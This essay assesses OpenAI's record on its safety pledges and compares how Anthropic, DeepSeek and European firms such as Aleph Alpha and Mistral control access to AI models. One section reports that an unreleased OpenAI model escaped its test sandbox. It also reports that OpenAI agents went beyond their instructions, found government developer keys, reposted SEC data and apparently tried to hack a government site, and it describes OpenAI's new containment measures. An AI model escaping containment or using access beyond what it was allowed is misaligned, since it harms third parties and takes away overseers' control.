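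Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Their attorneys general allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers that doesn't discuss sex or suicide, according to a headline on Fortune's *OpenAI* page. No court has ruled on the states' allegations. If the lawsuits bring out internal documents, the public may learn how often the company weighed safety against popularity after April 2025.

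### What became of the safety pledges

"Betrayed ideals" is a vague charge, but some of OpenAI's promises are specific enough to check. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI has never invoked the clause, but it hasn't clearly broken it, because the company itself judges whether a competitor is close enough and careful enough.

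In July 2023 OpenAI founded a team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to find ways for people to control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both men resigned in May 2024, in the same week as the GPT-4o presentation, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team never received anything near the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

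The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because of the words "to date". OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the first figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or roughly 2 per cent of the second. The comparison is rough, because "secured" may have included computers on order. Still, OpenAI could have kept its word while putting a very small share of its resources into the problem, though on the available evidence it didn't keep it.

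Other pledges have a more mixed record. In July 2023, OpenAI was among the companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including testing models before release. OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress that October and announced a Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring and responding to dangerous abilities. The *Washington Post* later reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet its launch date. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 it added a clause to the framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. The clause is understandable for a company in a race, but it makes OpenAI's promise depend on what its least careful competitor does.

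OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024. At the end of February 2026, Altman made a deal with the Pentagon to replace Anthropic, which had refused to let its AI power autonomous weapons or help with mass surveillance. WNYC Studios pointed out that he had publicly supported Anthropic's position days earlier. Altman said OpenAI's contract contained limits on both uses.

Some of these promises now have legal force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that sets out how its practices match the EU's code of practice for AI models and a California law. Under that law, large developers still write most of their safety rules themselves, but they have to publish and follow them or face fines.

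### The training pauses of 2026

When the series appeared in May 2026, "loss of control" was the least supported part of its thesis. That changed in July, after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, and OpenAI disclosed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the pause affected OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

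A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the agents found developer keys for a Department of Education service and posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. They do not appear to have disclosed anything secret. The testing organisation Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

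OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Around the same time, it cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Sicherheitsbedenken* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

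These measures took money and time, and a company that cared only about products would have avoided them. They are the best evidence that OpenAI has not completely betrayed its founding ideals. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. Keeping experimental models off the internet is also a fairly basic precaution. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman and his interviewer debated whether the company had taken security seriously before the Hugging Face attack.

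OpenAI now says it will argue for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop", and it quotes its chief scientist, Pachocki, as calling for "extreme caution". This is closer to its charter than anything the company had said for some years, though so far it is only another pledge.

### OpenAI's case for money and gradual release

OpenAI says in its defence that it could not have pursued its mission without becoming a large business, and the figures support this. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so that model alone would have used up most of the nonprofit's $130 million in donations. A charity could have studied the dangers of other companies' models more cheaply, but it would have had little influence on how they built them. Google's rush to release Bard is one reason to doubt that OpenAI has used its own influence well.

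The company's second argument is that society needs to meet AI in small steps. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, Altman wrote that gradual release gives people and governments time to adapt and lets the company find mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that after machines passed the popular version of the Turing test, which asks whether a computer can be mistaken for a human in conversation, "not much about the world changed".

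For most people that is true. The flattering update even supports the argument, since use revealed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company corrected it within days. But it was users who found the fault, and learning this way harms people as vulnerable as Dennis more than it harms the company. Gradual release also doesn't protect against models that escape before release, and the model that left its sandbox in the summer of 2026 had never been on sale.

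## Who controls the models: Claude Mythos, DeepSeek and Aleph Alpha

*Rote Linien*, the last episode of the series, covers Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. *Die OpenAI Story (6/6)* (2026), the accompanying Deutschlandfunk text by the series' four makers, says that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos is finding thousands of security flaws in software and that only the big technology companies get access to it. The text calls the AI revolution "an experiment on us all" (translated) and asks how "we" can keep democratic control.

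These complaints are hard to reconcile. If AI is an experiment on everyone, withholding a dangerous model from most people makes the experiment smaller. The podcast's makers are probably less worried about how many people get access than about who makes that decision.

### Who got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 along with Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The eleven outside partners named in the announcement are seven large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia), two computer security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the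 Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports freely available software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Bellan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries* that the first 50 or so partners included the US government.

The word "only" is therefore wrong, although big companies dominated the published list. Other journalists used similar shorthand in April. Fortune (2026) wrote of "Big Tech and cybersecurity firms", and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described the partners as more than 40 of the world's biggest tech companies. The shorthand leaves out the Linux Foundation, which matters because Linux runs most of the world's servers. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support or secure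 free software, much less than the $100 million in free use of Mythos it promised participants.

At least four of the eleven partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Billions of people depend on these companies' products, so any sensible list would have included them, and their inclusion doesn't prove favouritism. But outsiders could not check how Anthropic had picked the organisations it didn't name.

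Two weeks after the episode appeared, its claim about access was out of date. On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos, bringing the total to around 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organisations came from more than 15 countries, including Germany and France, the Free Press Journal reported. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, many were in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, telecommunications and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

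The eight weeks that European authorities had to wait for access were a better argument for the makers. In mid-April Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, thought that Mythos could affect the country's national security, according to SWR's *Wie gefährlich ist eine KI wie „Claude Mythos“?* (2026), a radio item by Schmalzried, Kilg and Espenlaub's colleagues at the station. Anthropic told the European Commission only at the end of May that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American government could try out the model during those two months, while ENISA had to wait for an invitation from Anthropic, a company in San Francisco.

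In June Anthropic also said that all its customers would get models of this class within weeks, as 9to5Mac (2026) reported. It has since split the product into Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is only for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third of the April preview's price, so most security teams will probably find it harder to get Anthropic's approval than to pay for the model.

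### Should Anthropic have made the choice?

Anthropic restricted Mythos because attackers as well as defenders could have used its skills, and the company did not yet have safeguards that reliably blocked the most dangerous uses. It also expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models before long, so it wanted to give the people who maintain important software a head start.

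This was a good reason in April 2026. When Apple or the Linux developers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers would have had it before the repairs were ready. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted launch a departure from how companies had previously released their best models.

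The objection is that a private company made a decision about public security. Power stations and hospitals in countries where Anthropic had no partners ran software with the same flaws, and their users had no say in who could look for those flaws first. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is good advertising. On 1 June it announced that it had filed to go public, after a funding round that valued it at nearly $1 trillion, according to Bellan. These concerns don't make the decision wrong, but they are a reason not to let the company make the next one alone.

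Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in April that an independent body bringing together public and private organisations "might be the ideal home" for such projects in the medium term, but in the autumn it was still doing the vetting itself.

Governments still had some power, though. Later in the year, Anthropic apologised to customers when Mythos 5 became unavailable, then restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls. Those controls gave an elected government more power over a frontier model than OpenAI's board had over its chief executive in 2023. But German voters have no say in American export policy, so the answer to the makers' question about how "we" can keep democratic control depends a good deal on whether "we" means Americans or Germans.

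### DeepSeek and the Tiananmen massacre

Two years before *Rote Linien*, Espenlaub had looked at another side of the same problem in the 7 May 2024 episode of *Der KI-Podcast*, which was about chatbots that refuse to answer. According to the show notes collected by My Podcast Data, a chapter of about ten minutes is titled "Fritz and DeepSeek: who decides what AI models say?" (translated). The chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was still little known in Germany then, but became famous around the world the following January.

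The example in the notes is the Tiananmen massacre. In June 1989 the Chinese army shot its way into central Beijing to end weeks of pro-democracy protests, killing hundreds and possibly thousands of people. The Chinese government has suppressed public discussion of the killings ever since. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a company that let its chatbot discuss the massacre freely would risk its business. When DeepSeek became popular abroad, journalists in several countries found that it would not discuss the killings.

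The example was well chosen because it separates two kinds of refusal that look alike to the user. A chatbot that won't discuss a massacre protects a government from its citizens, while one that won't help with a weapon protects other people from the user. The notes also link to a study by the American research organisation RAND on whether chatbots give away more dangerous information about biological weapons than a Google search does. The next chapter was about whether chatbots should always answer every question, and few listeners with both examples in mind would have said yes.

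Western companies also decide what their models say. Two weeks later Schmalzried and Kilg presented an episode on how "woke" AI should be, with a chapter on how AI models acquire a political slant. Its notes link to OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and was published the day after the DeepSeek episode. American users don't get to vote on such rules, but they can read and criticise them, newspapers can report on them, and people who dislike them can switch to a competitor. This differs greatly from China, where every chatbot offered to the public has to follow the same censorship rules.

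The split between Fable and Mythos raises Espenlaub's question again, because Anthropic decides what the same model will answer and for whom. Its reasons are much better than the Chinese censors', but a researcher whose application it rejects can appeal only to Anthropic.

### Aleph Alpha's attempt to compete with OpenAI

Building models in Europe is one way to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies. For several years, Germany's best-known candidate for this was Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg. Jonas Andrulis, who had managed AI research at Apple, founded it in 2019 with Samuel Weinbach. Its language model, Luminous, was for companies and public authorities, not the general public.

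The notes for the podcast's episode on how language models work (28 May 2024) link to an article about Aleph Alpha on the site of 1E9, the magazine Espenlaub was also working for. The article's web address describes the company as "the German AI hope" (translated), taking on OpenAI with transparency and explainability. 1E9 used almost the same words to introduce Andrulis as a speaker. The notes don't name the article's author, and none of the hosts is known to have given a verdict on Aleph Alpha or its French competitor Mistral.

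To make its models explainable, Aleph Alpha had developed a method that weakens a model's attention to one part of a text at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. If the answer depends on a particular sentence, its probability drops sharply when attention to that sentence is weakened, and the software can highlight the sentence for the user. An official who has to justify a decision could check which passage of a file an answer rested on. But the method doesn't show whether the model interpreted the passage correctly, or what it had learned in training.

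In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million, with the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, among the main investors. According to Wikipedia's *Aleph Alpha*, trade journalists later found that only €110 million of it was equity (money in exchange for shares), while €300 million was research funding for a subsidiary and €60 million was promised orders. The company had hoped for sales of $6 million in 2023 but took in less than €1 million and lost €18.9 million.

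OpenAI had far more money by then. Microsoft's reported commitments to it, about $11 billion, came to roughly 90 times Aleph Alpha's new equity. The comparison is a little unfair because much of Microsoft's contribution came as computing time. If Aleph Alpha's research money and orders are included, the ratio is still more than 20 to one. OpenAI's sales were running at $1.3 billion a year in October 2023, according to press reports. Training a single model like GPT-4 would have used up nearly all of Aleph Alpha's new equity.

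Three months after the podcast linked to the 1E9 article, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to outperform OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that its new main product, PhariaAI, was software that helps companies and authorities use AI models, including its competitors' models. Aleph Alpha still planned to develop language models but no longer built its business around them. This was probably the right decision, though the company's 2023 accounts suggest that it came late.

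The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Andrulis later had to step down as chief executive, a few months before the Canadian AI company Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha. TechCrunch's *Why Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha* notes that his departure and the change of strategy had made it less clear who was leading Aleph Alpha and in what direction, though it still had a team of 250.

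### The sale to Cohere

In April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha presented their plan as a merger, but its terms look like those of a purchase. Cohere's shareholders were to get about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, according to a *Handelsblatt* report that Infinity Compliance reproduced. At the reported valuation of $20 billion, the stake of Aleph Alpha's shareholders would be worth about $2 billion on paper. That is a respectable result for a company with such small sales, though not what German politicians had hoped for when they called the company an answer to OpenAI.

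The Schwarz Group promised the combined company €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). That is more than the whole package of November 2023. The group also provides the cloud computing, so it stands to earn from Cohere as both a supplier and an investor. Many of Aleph Alpha's customers are public bodies in the EU, and the company cited these relationships as a major reason for the merger, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

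The two companies signed the final agreement on 16 September. The business operates as Cohere, a Canadian company in which Aleph Alpha's former owners hold a small minority stake. It has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and plans to keep Heidelberg as a research centre. Weinbach was to become chief research officer, and Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer was to become chief operating officer. On 13 November, Cohere counted Aleph Alpha among four takeovers it had completed that year.

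Aleph Alpha still builds models, however. On 3 October, it released Kolibri ("hummingbird"), a language model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). Kolibri has 78 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, but uses only about 3.5 billion of them for each word or part of a word, which keeps it cheap to run. Aleph Alpha trained it from scratch on computers in Germany and Finland, and anyone may download it, according to Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026). According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), it is not the best model of its kind, and its strengths are its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency.

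### Mistral and Europe's chances

Being in Europe does not fully explain Aleph Alpha's small budget, since Mistral, in Paris, raised much more. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in the spring of 2023, and that December it raised €385 million, about three and a half times the equity in Aleph Alpha's round a month earlier. In September 2026 it announced another €3 billion, at a valuation of €21 billion, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). It has needed foreign help, since American investors led the 2023 round and it trains its models on Nvidia's chips.

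Mistral is still small next to the American companies. bks-lab's *AI Weekly #14/2026* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in April. That is about 35 times Mistral's valuation five months later, and OpenAI's funding round in March was larger than Mistral's by a similar factor. With so much less money, a European company is unlikely to lead in the most expensive models unless training becomes far cheaper or governments contribute far more than they have so far.

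Mistral and Cohere are, according to BetaKit, the only leading AI companies outside the United States and China. Both are pursuing the market for what the industry calls sovereign AI, systems that let governments and companies keep their data at home and out of reach of American or Chinese law. This market seems realistic, because a tax office that wants to summarise letters doesn't need the world's best model and may reasonably accept a weaker one that no foreign government can cut off.

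For this kind of work, European models do give voters more control. A German ministry can run Kolibri on its own computers and ask developers in Heidelberg how they trained it. It could also download a DeepSeek model, but that would come with Chinese rules about what may be said. Local models help much less with the dangers in *Rote Linien*. If the best tool for finding flaws in a hospital's software is American, the hospital needs Anthropic's approval to use it, and the US government has already shown that it can interrupt access. Regulators in Berlin and Brussels can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but they can't force a company to offer it there. They would have more influence if public agencies could test such models before release, or if the independent body that Anthropic suggested in April existed and included Europeans.
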